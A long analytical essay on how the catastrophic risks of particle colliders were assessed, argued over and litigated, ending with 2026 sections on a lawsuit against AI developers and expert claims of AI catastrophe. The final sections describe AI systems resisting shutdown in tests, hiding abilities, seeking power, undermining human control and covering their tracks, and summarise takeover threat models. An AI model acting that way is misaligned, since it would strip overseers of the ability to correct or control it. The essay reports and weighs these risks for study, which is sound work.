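The first Brookhaven report called upper bounds on the risk of 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000, based on the Moon's survival, "a comfortable margin of error". A risk of 1 in 10,000 amounts to 600,000 expected deaths. Jaffe and colleagues removed the phrase after Kent criticised it. In the revised report, they declined to say what upper limit was acceptable or to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity, and said the case for safety rested on physical theory.

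Kent considered this an adequate scientific response, but he thought Brookhaven should have asked the government to approve RHIC again. The second version reached the same verdict for different reasons. The first had presented the evidence from nature as sufficient without theory, whereas the second depended on the theory being right. Officials might well have accepted that, but they should have had the chance to decide.

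In a note added to his paper in July 2015, Kent suggested how four able physicists could have found 1 in 10,000 comfortable. They may have taken the Moon's survival as stronger evidence against a small risk at RHIC than it is. They had calculated that if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving that is e^(−10,000), or effectively zero. But if the risk at RHIC is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets falls to one, and the Moon's chance of surviving is e^(−1), or 37%, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size.

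The note also corrects an error noticed by Eric Johnson, the law professor who wrote about the LHC. Earlier versions of Kent's paper, including the one in the journal, had doubled the weakest of the Brookhaven bounds. Kent also marked the bounds as approximate, because they depend on how unlikely a hypothesis must make the Moon's survival before one rejects it. At 95% confidence, the standard used earlier for the office worker's lift, the bounds would be about three times weaker. The note mistakenly gives one figure as 1 in 36,788, where its method yields about 1 in 272,000. None of this affects Kent's argument, which concerns differences of many powers of ten.

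### Kent's stricter limits

Kent then asked what limit would be consistent with rules that governments already apply. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required the risk of serious harm from a nuclear waste site to stay below 1 in 100,000 per year, and wanted operators to keep reducing it until it was below 1 in a million. These figures applied to the people most exposed, and the accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten. Kent took the rule to mean that a chance of more than 1 in a million per year of killing about five people is unacceptable. The world's population is about a billion times larger than five, so the equivalent limit for killing everyone is

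1 in a million ÷ 1 billion = 1 in 10¹⁵ per year

and he thought an acceptable risk should be far below even that.

Kent got a stricter limit by counting future generations. If 10 billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for 100 years, about 10¹⁷ people have yet to live. That is 10 million times the present population, so the limit falls to 1 in 10²² per year. He offered this as a crude starting point for discussion.

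Both steps are open to challenge. The British rule can also be read as limiting the risk to each person, however many are exposed. A catastrophe risk of 1 in a million per year would then comply, and the bound from supernovae would easily be low enough. Kent's limit follows only if deaths are added together. To justify counting future generations, he cited the British board's principle that people living later deserve at least as much protection as people living now. But that principle covers harm to people who will exist, and does not settle whether preventing someone from existing is a loss comparable to a death. Kent conceded that it was hard to say who bears this loss. He suggested asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving the planet habitable. Those who answer no do not need a limit stricter than 1 in 10¹⁵.

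Critics also told Kent that such limits were Utopian and would stop much more than collider experiments. He replied that nobody had shown this, and that more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened the bounds for RHIC. The bounds on vacuum decay support him, since even the one for gold nuclei, 2 in 10²⁶ over ten years, meets his strictest limit. For strangelets, the strongest lunar bound is about 2,000 times too weak to meet the limit of 1 in 10¹⁵. The harder problem is that the argument behind a bound may be wrong, and few people could honestly claim that the chance of a mistake hiding a catastrophe is below 1 in 10¹⁵, however strong the bound seems.

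### "Absurd"

Alvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists who derived the bound from supernovae, told New Scientist in 2000 that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent quoted this as a warning against trusting scientists' expertise on risk, but De Rújula's position has some merit.

Calogero explained that a probability can mean two things. The chance of rolling a two with a die describes what happens over many rolls. But whether negatively charged strangelets are stable is a fact about nature, and calling their stability improbable only describes our ignorance. Kapusta made a similar point by comparing RHIC to a lottery, which someone eventually wins, whereas RHIC might run forever without any danger. The 120 expected deaths are therefore not an average that would emerge if the experiment were repeated often enough, because no one would ever die if strangelets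 cannot do what people feared.

De Rújula's objection works only if a probability that reflects this kind of ignorance should not be multiplied by the stakes, or if a small enough probability can be treated as zero. The physicist Gary Feldman took the second view when Hemel asked Harvard physicists about RHIC in *The End of the World As We Know It*. He said the risk was so close to zero that weighing it against the benefits was no help. But people often have to act without knowing a fact. A patient's lump is either malignant or harmless, and a surgeon who doesn't know which still has to weigh the chance of cancer against the dangers of operating. And anyone who treats small probabilities as zero still has to choose a threshold.

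A better defence would be to object to multiplying a *bound* on the risk by the population when a much lower estimate is available. That objection is reasonable if someone can defend the estimate, but defending it for strangelets requires the theory that the bounds were supposed to make unnecessary.

### The asteroid test

Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed comparing the risk from colliders with the natural risk of extinction. Brookhaven staff sent Marburger a memorandum about it in February 2000. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Kent estimated the resulting risk of human extinction at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year, allowing for the chance that some people would survive. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about 1 in a billion per year or, in a stricter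 form, very small compared with that. The bound from supernovae is 2 in a billion per year, so it narrowly fails even the looser form.

One advantage of the test is that nobody chose its number to suit a particular experiment. It also reflects the sensible idea that a risk far smaller than one we already live with barely changes humanity's prospects. But it assumes that living with one danger shows a willingness to accept another of similar size. Kent rejected this assumption by imagining an industry that kills 10,000 people a year who never agreed to the risk. Those deaths would not be justified by the fact that far more people die naturally.

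The asteroid risk isn't fixed either, since people can look for asteroids and may be able to deflect them. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book on catastrophes, Parson (2007) put the expected deaths from asteroids of all sizes at 1,000 to 10,000 per year. He agreed with Posner that governments should spend more on the problem than the $4 million a year they were spending. If they are right, the benchmark is a risk that people tolerate largely because they have neglected it.

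### Posner's costs and benefits

None of the limits discussed so far accounts for the experiment's benefits. Posner tried to include them by expressing everything in money. According to Parson, he valued RHIC's benefits at $250 million a year, which left a profit of about $400 million over the machine's life after its costs. He put the cost of the end of the world at $600 trillion, by doubling the 6 billion deaths to allow for future lives and valuing each life at $50,000. With a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster per year over ten years, the expected loss came to about $500 million, which turned the profit into a net loss of about $100 million.

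The sum is useful for showing what a decision depends on, but the inputs are too uncertain to support the answer:

- Posner's probability was a figure between the Brookhaven and CERN groups' upper bounds, so the $500 million is not a best guess at the loss. With the bound from supernovae, it falls to $10 million. Hemel reports that Posner's 1 in 10 million covered the whole decade, which would cut the loss to about $50 million and leave RHIC in profit.
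- Economists usually value a life in a rich country at several million dollars. Posner cut this a hundredfold for very unlikely deaths, arguing that people tend to ignore tiny risks. Parson found the cut unjustified. People already pay less to avoid a smaller risk, without valuing their lives any less. Conventional values would make the loss 40 to 100 times larger.
- Posner counted one future life for each person alive, whereas Kent counted 10 million. On Kent's count, even the bound from supernovae would imply a loss of about $10 trillion a year, far more than any plausible benefit.
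- Posner himself suspected that RHIC's benefits might be close to zero. If they were $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the machine would not have been worth building even without the risk.

The method requires putting the value of knowledge and the loss of humanity on one scale. Parson doubted that this is possible. He thought people disagree about colliders because some value restraint and others value exploration, and that officials would probably use such calculations to justify a decision they had already made. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck found that conventional cost-benefit analysis can also go wrong when it considers one possible catastrophe at a time, because each affects how much people would pay to avert the others.

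Kent accepted part of the case for counting benefits, agreeing that RHIC's research might one day contribute to a discovery that saves many lives and that the chance of this could easily exceed 1 in 10¹⁵. But he pointed out that an argument from benefits can show only that a risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible, and Brookhaven had told the public that there was no risk to weigh against the benefits.

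### Compton's limit

Pearl Buck attributed to Arthur Compton a limit of three in a million. Whether or not he really said it, this is the only limit in these cases that anyone is supposed to have set before the experiment, and it is also the loosest. The world had a little over two billion people in 1945, so the limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. It rests on the benefit being exceptional. Someone who believed that the bomb would shorten a war that was killing millions each year, or keep Germany from getting it first, could find 7,000 expected deaths terrible but defensible. That reasoning does not apply to a physics experiment that could wait. And billions of people outside the project, many in countries not at war, would have shared the danger without their consent.

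The table compares the limits with the main bound from supernovae, which is 2 in 100 million over ten years, or 2 in a billion per year. It uses a population of 6 billion throughout. Ord and colleagues chose their limit of 1,000 expected deaths, in a population of 6.5 billion, only as an illustration.

| Standard | Highest acceptable risk | Expected deaths | Does the bound meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
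| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million, for one test | 18,000 | Yes |
| Ord and colleagues' illustration | 1.5 in 10 million | 900 | Yes |
| Asteroid test, looser form | 1 in a billion per year | 6 per year | No, by a factor of 2 |
| Kent, negligible risk | Well below 1.6 in 10 billion | Well below 1 | No |
| Kent, from radiation rules | Far below 1 in 10¹⁵ per year | Far below 1 in 100,000 years | No |
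| Kent, with future generations | Far below 1 in 10²² per year | Far below 1 in a trillion years, counting only people now alive | No |

The loosest and strictest limits on acceptable risk differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁶. Choosing a different limit could therefore affect the decision more than years spent improving the upper bound on the actual risk a thousandfold.

### Who should set the limit

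In practice, laboratories set the limit implicitly by accepting their reviewers' judgement that a risk was small enough. The reviewers understand the physics best, but that gives them no special authority on how much danger other people should accept. Kent wanted the limit agreed before anyone proposed a particular experiment, when nobody would yet know which machines a given limit would allow.

A government has a better claim to decide, since it answers to voters and pays for the research. But it also has an interest in not wasting the money it has already spent, and the US government represents only about one in twenty of the people a disaster at RHIC would have killed.

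Posner wanted Congress to consider creating a "federal catastrophic-risks assessment board". As Kapusta quotes the proposal, the board would review all projects in fields such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics and forbid any that created "an undue risk to human survival". A standing board could apply the same standard to different fields and would not depend on any one laboratory. But "undue" does not specify a limit, so the board would still have to choose among standards as far apart as those in the table. Posner also wanted law schools to train more lawyers who were comfortable with science. Kapusta liked this idea but noted that the few law students with scientific backgrounds tend to go into patent law, which pays better.

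Mangano, one of CERN's 2008 reviewers, was much more hostile to outsiders' ideas for managing collider risk. In a talk that quoted Posner's proposal at the start, he called the risk-mitigation proposals prompted by particle physics "if not just useless, irresponsible", and said they showed a basic misunderstanding. His criticism would apply to a board of lawyers that tried to redo the calculations on white dwarfs, but much less to one that set a risk limit and left physicists to show whether they could meet it, because physics cannot determine how many expected deaths an experiment should be allowed to risk.

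An international body would represent more of the people at risk than Posner's federal board would, though governments would have to agree to be bound by it. CERN's proposed 100 TeV collider would be a good first case, since the body could agree on a risk limit long before the machine is built.

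## Answering critics after the review, in print and in court

By late June 2008, CERN had published its conclusion that the LHC was safe, and the first beam was less than three months away. That summer, two German scientists publicly disagreed. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga developed a physical model of a dangerous black hole and tested it against the reviewers' calculations. Otto Rössler, a chemist at the University of Tübingen, argued that physicists had misunderstood general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

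### Plaga's radiating black hole

CERN's reviewers had considered black holes that evaporate at once and, for the sake of argument, black holes that never radiate at all. Plaga proposed one that radiates weakly while it is small and more strongly as it grows. He took the idea from a 2002 model by the physicists Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, which allows for the energy a black hole loses as it radiates. For a black hole of mass M, the two formulas he compared are

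power in ordinary space = k / M²

power in Plaga's model = k × M / M_N³

where k is the same constant in both and M_N is the mass at which they agree. Well below M_N, the black hole radiates so little that it can survive and feed.

Plaga worked through an example with M_N at 190,000 kilograms and one extra dimension, curved on a scale of 100 nanometres. Using Giddings and Mangano's formulas for growth, he found that a black hole at rest in the Earth would reach one kilogram in under three milliseconds. It would then emit 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, which is about a third of the power the Earth receives from the Sun, or 12 megatons of TNT every second. The pressure of this radiation would keep the black hole from growing further. If it stopped near the surface, it would look like a nuclear explosion beside the collider.

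In a white dwarf, the same object would be hard to notice, because it would give off only about one ten-thousandth of the energy the star loses by cooling. It would take more than ten billion times the star's present age to consume the star. If Plaga was right, the survival of white dwarfs was no evidence against this kind of black hole.

Plaga mentioned one weak point only in a footnote. At the rate Giddings and Mangano had estimated, a suitable white dwarf would trap 10,000 black holes within 20 million years, and together the black holes would give off as much energy as the star itself. He suggested that the black holes might merge and wrote that the question needed further study.

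Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied in three pages and did not raise this problem. Their main objection concerned the black hole's size. In the usual theory, a black hole's radius determines its temperature, and the two together determine how much it radiates. A black hole with a radius of 100 nanometres should emit about 0.1 microwatts, 10²³ times less than Plaga's figure. They thought he had wrongly used the relation between mass and radius that holds in ordinary space, where a black hole of that mass would be at least 10¹⁵ times smaller.

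They also argued that white dwarfs would still be consumed in Plaga's scenario, and that such a large departure from Hawking's result was implausible for a black hole this big, but they gave each argument only a sentence and put off explaining it. They accused Plaga of misquoting them by leaving out an "or", and of citing selectively by omitting the abstract of a talk by William Unruh, who called Hawking's derivation "nonsense" but the effect "almost certainly right".

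In a revised version, Plaga restored the "or", quoted Unruh's abstract and denied making the main mistake. He wrote that he had taken the power from Casadio and Harms's formula and had used the ordinary formula only to set its scale. This describes his method accurately but does not answer the objection. He meant to describe a black hole whose radiation is suppressed, but his black hole shines 10²³ times more brightly than the usual theory predicts for its size, and he did not explain where the extra power comes from. Giddings and Mangano seem to have won this part of the argument, though that would be easier to judge if they had given the explanations they promised.

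Casadio and Harms examined the question themselves in 2009, with Sergio Fabi, and argued against catastrophic growth. Plaga agreed that black holes would stay small if M_N was below about 13,000 kilograms, but did not accept that larger values were unreasonable. By one of their formulas, M_N would exceed that limit if the extra dimension was curved on a scale above 15 micrometres. Experiments had so far ruled out only scales above 44 micrometres, so experimenters could address part of the disagreement by testing smaller scales.

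Plaga's second argument did not depend on his model. Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes with masses at least three times the energy at which gravity becomes strong, because physicists cannot reliably describe lighter ones. Plaga thought this limit was sensible for research but not for a safety study, since the LHC might make lighter black holes. If these interacted less with matter than expected, they might pass through a white dwarf. With two extra dimensions, a less than tenfold reduction in the interaction would be enough.

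The three-page reply does not mention this argument, and in 2009 Johnson found that CERN had still not answered it. The argument matters more now because the later evidence that the LHC cannot make black holes depends on the same factor of three. The reviewers could have answered it in a paragraph by pointing out that these light objects would still have to lose their charge without decaying.

Plaga also proposed three precautions. CERN could raise the collision energy in steps of about a factor of two, avoid running the collider while analysing only a tiny fraction of the collisions, and set the detectors to catch long-lived black holes so that operators could stop the machine. Giddings and Mangano did not discuss these either. CERN did begin collisions at no more than half the design energy, but only because an electrical fault had damaged the machine.

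### Rössler's infinite distance

Rössler had trained in immunology and become a recognised pioneer of chaos theory, with more than 300 papers. Two journals rejected his work on the LHC. In general relativity, an object falling towards a black hole takes infinitely long to reach the edge, as measured by a distant observer's clock. Rössler concluded from this that the true distance to the edge is infinite, and therefore that black holes cannot evaporate.

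CERN never replied to him formally. According to Johnson, it was mindful of publicity and arranged for Hermann Nicolai, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, to comment. It then posted the comments on a website about its environmental record, away from its pages on science and safety.

In a one-page response, Nicolai objected that Rössler's infinite distance to the edge of a black hole comes from a choice of coordinates, the labels physicists give to points in space and time. A Mercator map similarly puts the North Pole infinitely far up the sheet, although explorers have reached it. Whether a black hole radiates cannot depend on the choice of coordinates either. Rössler had also drawn on a theory of gravity by Max Abraham, a rival of Einstein's, which predicts that gravity does not bend light, but astronomers have measured the bending to one part in 10,000. Finally,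 Nicolai pointed out that Rössler contradicted himself, because if the edge were infinitely far away, a black hole could not form in a finite time and the LHC could not make one.

On 1 August 2008 KET, the committee that represents Germany's particle physicists, issued a press release, *Experten bestätigen* (2008), in which its chairman, Peter Mättig, said that physicists could "guarantee" the LHC's safety. He argued that about 100,000 protons with at least the energy of the LHC's collisions strike the Earth every second, yet the Earth and Sun still exist. Giddings and Mangano had explained weeks earlier why this argument fails for neutral black holes. The committee also described the members of CERN's in-house assessment group as independent experts.

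In a 2011 post on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, Rössler complained that CERN had known of his results for years, refused to cite them and relied on Nicolai alone. He also argued that neutron star cores are superfluid, presumably meaning that black holes could pass through them without friction, but the safety case relied mainly on white dwarfs. In another Lifeboat Foundation post earlier that year, he had addressed his findings to German courts and the United Nations Security Council.

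Rössler had the weaker argument but got the more complete technical answer, probably because his mistakes could be explained on one page. Plaga got a technical answer to one argument and no reply to the other. Johnson suspects that Giddings and Mangano stopped because further debate would have made an outsider look credible. That worry is reasonable with a campaigner who will dispute every rebuttal, but it is a poor reason to ignore a specific gap in a published calculation, because readers then cannot tell whether the experts have an answer.

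Ellis, one of the reviewers, was less patient in a talk to CERN colleagues in August 2008, in which he called the LHC's critics "nuts". He said the best answer was to get the machine working, and that within weeks everyone would know the safety group was right. But by his colleagues' figures, a dangerous black hole could take hundreds of thousands of years to consume the Earth, so a few weeks without disaster would not have shown that the group was right.

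### The LHC in court

Some opponents went to court. Treaties protect CERN from legal action in Switzerland and France, so most of them brought cases against governments that helped to pay for it. None of the judges in the five cases assessed the physics.

| Court | Request | Decision | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich district court, 2008 | Protect the plaintiff's life from the LHC | Dismissed | CERN's immunity |
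| US district court, Hawaii, 2008 | Halt the LHC until US agencies had studied its environmental effects | Dismissed | No jurisdiction |
| US appeals court, 2010 | Revive the Hawaii case | Dismissed | No standing to sue; the US does not control CERN |
| European Court of Human Rights, 2008 | Halt the start-up with an interim order | Refused in a short email | None given |
| German Federal Constitutional Court, 2010 | Make Germany press CERN to limit the energy | Not accepted for decision | Complaint not substantiated |

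Walter Wagner, who had asked about black holes in 1999, and Luis Sancho brought the Hawaii case without a lawyer. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of "major Federal actions" in advance. *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, records that they feared strangelets, black holes and magnetic monopoles. The government submitted CERN's safety report in reply.

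Judge Helen Gillmor did not have to weigh the report, because the case turned on whether the LHC was a major federal action. The United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost. It had helped to build 38 of about 1,890 magnets and had no vote at CERN. She dismissed the case on 26 September 2008. The LHC was already out of action, having worked for only nine days, according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?*

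Gillmor first refused a brief from three physicists because nothing showed that they were really involved, but she later read it. One of the three was Frank Wilczek, whose letter had set off the strangelet scare. In her ruling she wrote that the "extremely complex debate is of concern to more than just the physicists", and suggested that it belonged in politics.

The appeals court dealt with the case more briefly. Zyga (2010), in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*, quotes its finding that "speculative fear of future harm" does not give a person standing to sue. The judges added that a missing American impact statement would not be the cause of any destruction of the Earth, because the United States had no control over CERN. Calling the fear speculative is in a sense a judgement about the danger, but the judges based it on how little Wagner had alleged.

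The German case produced the most developed legal standard. A German citizen living in Zurich wanted her government to limit the LHC to energies already used elsewhere until someone had refuted the warnings empirically. She feared that the Earth might have less than five years left, close to Rössler's estimate. Two lower courts rejected her request. The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG 2010) agreed that she did not have to wait for a full trial, since the LHC would probably reach the disputed energy first.

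The judges held that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act to protect life. If the possible harm is apocalyptic, current scientific knowledge must practically rule it out. This amounts to an unquantified limit on acceptable risk. They also held that citizens have no right to have every warning refuted by experiment, because large experiments would then be impossible. A complainant has to explain how the disaster would happen, and this one was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about" (as translated in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010)).

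The court also held that judges cannot settle a scientific controversy and should check only whether the government has assessed the risk responsibly. It said that most scientists who had considered the disaster scenarios regarded them as refuted. That was an overstatement if the scenarios included Plaga's second argument, which CERN's reviewers had not addressed.

A later German ruling did reach a conclusion about the science. According to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, officials in North Rhine-Westphalia reported that a hazard was impossible given CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008. This conclusion relied on the laboratory's own reviews, so it added no independent check.

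### Johnson's four questions

Johnson thought courts should be able to hear such cases. If judges always decline, a scientific community can impose a risk on everyone without answering to the law, but if they halt whatever they cannot understand, anyone can stop a complicated experiment with a frivolous objection. He proposed that they examine the people involved and their methods. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* had done something similar when it blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that struck the shuttle.

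A judge would first ask whether the theory behind the safety argument is weak. Outsiders can partly gauge this from how new the theory is and how quickly physicists are revising it. The LHC's safety case does badly on both measures, since its defenders had changed their main argument on black holes twice in nine years and Ellis himself called the physics "a fast moving subject". But the newest argument depended less on theories of black hole evaporation than the previous one did.

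The second question is how likely the scientists are to have made an ordinary mistake in their data, assumptions or arithmetic. Kent's corrections to the Brookhaven report showed that expert safety papers can contain such mistakes. Johnson noted that Giddings and Mangano took five of their eight white dwarfs from a single 2007 paper, and that the astronomers could not have known anyone would use their measurements to judge a machine's safety. The concern is fair, but one suitable star would be enough for the argument.

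The third question, credulity and neglect, covers honest errors that come from psychology and group culture. Johnson cited a search for free quarks in which the results matched the charges physicists expected. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a random number hidden in the data until the end, the match disappeared. His evidence about CERN is weaker. In the same August talk, Ellis asked who in the audience thought microscopic black holes would be stable, then said he was holding a laser. Johnson took this as a warning to dissenters, but it may have been just a joke.

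The last question is about bias from self-interest. Johnson wrote that if a drug company relied on a safety panel of five employees, it would be "a scandal of epic proportions". CERN does worst on this question, even allowing for the scarcity of disinterested experts. Johnson overstated the case in places. He described three of Brookhaven's four reviewers as experimenters planning to work at RHIC, but two of the four were theorists.

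Many physicists would object that a critic who suspects a mistake should point to it. Johnson accepted this as a rule for debates among scientists, but not when the public bears the risk and few outsiders can check the work. Lincoln, the Fermilab physicist, worried that a clever advocate could sway a court. In *But the World Might Explode*, the Atlantic Legal Foundation called the Hawaii suit an attempt at a "judicial veto" of valuable research.

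A judge can use the four questions to see that a safety argument may be wrong, but not to estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if it were. Most large laboratories, including those whose experiments are harmless, would also do badly on the questions about culture and self-interest. Poor answers therefore seem a better reason to order an independent review than to ban an experiment. Johnson remained agnostic about whether a court should stop the LHC. He thought a disaster was unlikely, but plausible enough to justify a hearing with sworn testimony and access to internal documents.

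### The suit against AI developers

On 12 November 2026 the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want to block further development of the most advanced AI models, Claims Journal reported that month in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

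These plaintiffs avoid some of the problems that defeated the LHC's opponents. The defendants have no treaty immunity, and they control the work the suit is meant to stop. These companies' leaders have also warned of danger, whereas CERN's reviewers denied there was any, so a judge would find it harder to dismiss the fear as the plaintiffs' speculation.

But a general warning does not explain how a particular model would cause a catastrophe, which is the kind of explanation the German judges demanded. California's Unfair Competition Law also requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property through the practice they challenge, a difficult condition for a suit about a disaster that has not happened. In early December 2026 the case was three weeks old and at its earliest stage.

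## Who reviews claims of AI catastrophe in 2026

Several bodies now assess AI, but none of the main ones has published a verdict on the claim that AI could kill most people. The German judges who rejected the complaint about the LHC could refer to years of published safety reviews, but a judge in the San Francisco suit against AI developers would find no comparable review of that claim.

### Warnings from inside the companies

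On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer. He wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he feared Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were pressing ahead with self-improving models that people might be unable to control.

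He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for a combined three years or so, including four months at Anthropic, though the headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) said he had spent three years at Anthropic. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested but still owned shares in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead companies to "skip steps in the oversight process".

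A reviewer could check some of what Coxon said, such as that models recognise when they are being tested. But his central claim was about what his colleagues believe. A reviewer could confirm that by asking them, but would still not know whether their beliefs are correct.

Two colleagues confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

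Hubinger's best guess of the risk is more than 10%, whereas the collider reviewers mostly published upper bounds. Hubinger gave no calculation. That month, *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that Hubinger considered current models low-risk, so the estimate mainly concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

Paul Christiano gave the fullest account of a mechanism. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked at the US government's centre for testing AI models. On 9 September he joined the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, described how people could lose control:

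- Companies fully automate AI research. OpenAI has predicted that this might be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years.
- The automated researchers build better automated researchers. Within six months, algorithms could improve more than they have since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago.
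- Companies train these systems to get as much reward as they can. That could lead the systems to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks.
- People permanently lose control of a superintelligent system, and then "most people could die".

Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He did not estimate how likely it is that most people would die if that happened.

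The warning with the most signatures, and also the mildest, is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, there were 1,224 signers a day later, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

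The letter's signers see "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that advance. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools would allow a slowdown if one became necessary. The letter does not ask for a slowdown now or mention deaths, so on its own it is not a catastrophe claim.

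### Arguments from outside the companies

Outsiders have argued at greater length that AI could cause a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who criticised Brookhaven's report on RHIC, and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI and does not build frontier models, the most advanced systems of their time.

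Developers make an AI model by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this process selects for good scores in training but doesn't determine what the system will want when it has more power. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy. People now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that supply almost none.

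A superintelligent system with such unintended goals would seek energy and materials that people need to live. It would also have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it, so developers would have to get its goals right the first time. The weakest step in this argument is probably the one from imperfect goals to fatal ones, because developers might notice and correct errors in weaker systems first. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that corrections that work on a weak system may fail on a much stronger one.

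The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more cautious argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), written while he worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He split the danger into six conditions and estimated the chance of each, given the ones before it, by 2070:

- People can build AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities (65%).
- They have strong incentives to build it (80%).
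- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use (40%).
- Some misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways (65%).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects (95%).

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The individual numbers are guesses, but a reviewer who disagrees can say which one is wrong and see how much the estimate changes. Carlsmith has since joined Anthropic, an AI developer.

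Journalists often quote such figures side by side, although they describe different events. The table also includes figures from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and from Amodei, which appear in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
| Paul Christiano | 4%, then 15% | Irreversible loss of control | One year, then three years |
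| Joe Carlsmith | 5%, later more than 10% | Existential catastrophe through loss of power to AI | By 2070 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Not given |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given |

Officials responded to the September warnings with their own opinions. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's claim as a "doom loop". Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators. Axios journalists took the warnings seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise". That is true of Coxon's posts but less true of Christiano's chain or Carlsmith's six conditions, parts of which a scientific panel could investigate.

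### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The panel's preliminary report (2026) describes three months of work, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The UN published the report on 1 July, before Coxon resigned.

The panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and that people lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. The body of the report does not mention human extinction or give a probability for any catastrophe.

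The panel's report examines several steps in Christiano's argument. In tests of automated research, AI agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour tasks. The panel treats these results as a minimum for what AI can do, because newer systems are better. As evidence about motives, the report cites laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also finds that current oversight cannot deal adequately with systems that hide their abilities or intentions.

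But the panel does not address how likely people are to lose control of AI, or how many would die if they did. It lists some areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, environmental effects and biological weapons, but loss of control is not among them. The list gives only examples, so the omission may mean little, but a reader cannot tell whether the panel found the question too uncertain to answer or did not consider it.

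The panel's mandate also limits it. It may not cover military AI, and it is supposed to inform policy without recommending any.

Its two chairs have been blunter in public. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The journalist Maria Ressa said the risks "to our species" were too high. By 22 September the tone had changed, at least in the press. Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reported that the panel had warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI, a warning that gives the public no measure of the danger.

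### Conflicts of interest on the UN panel

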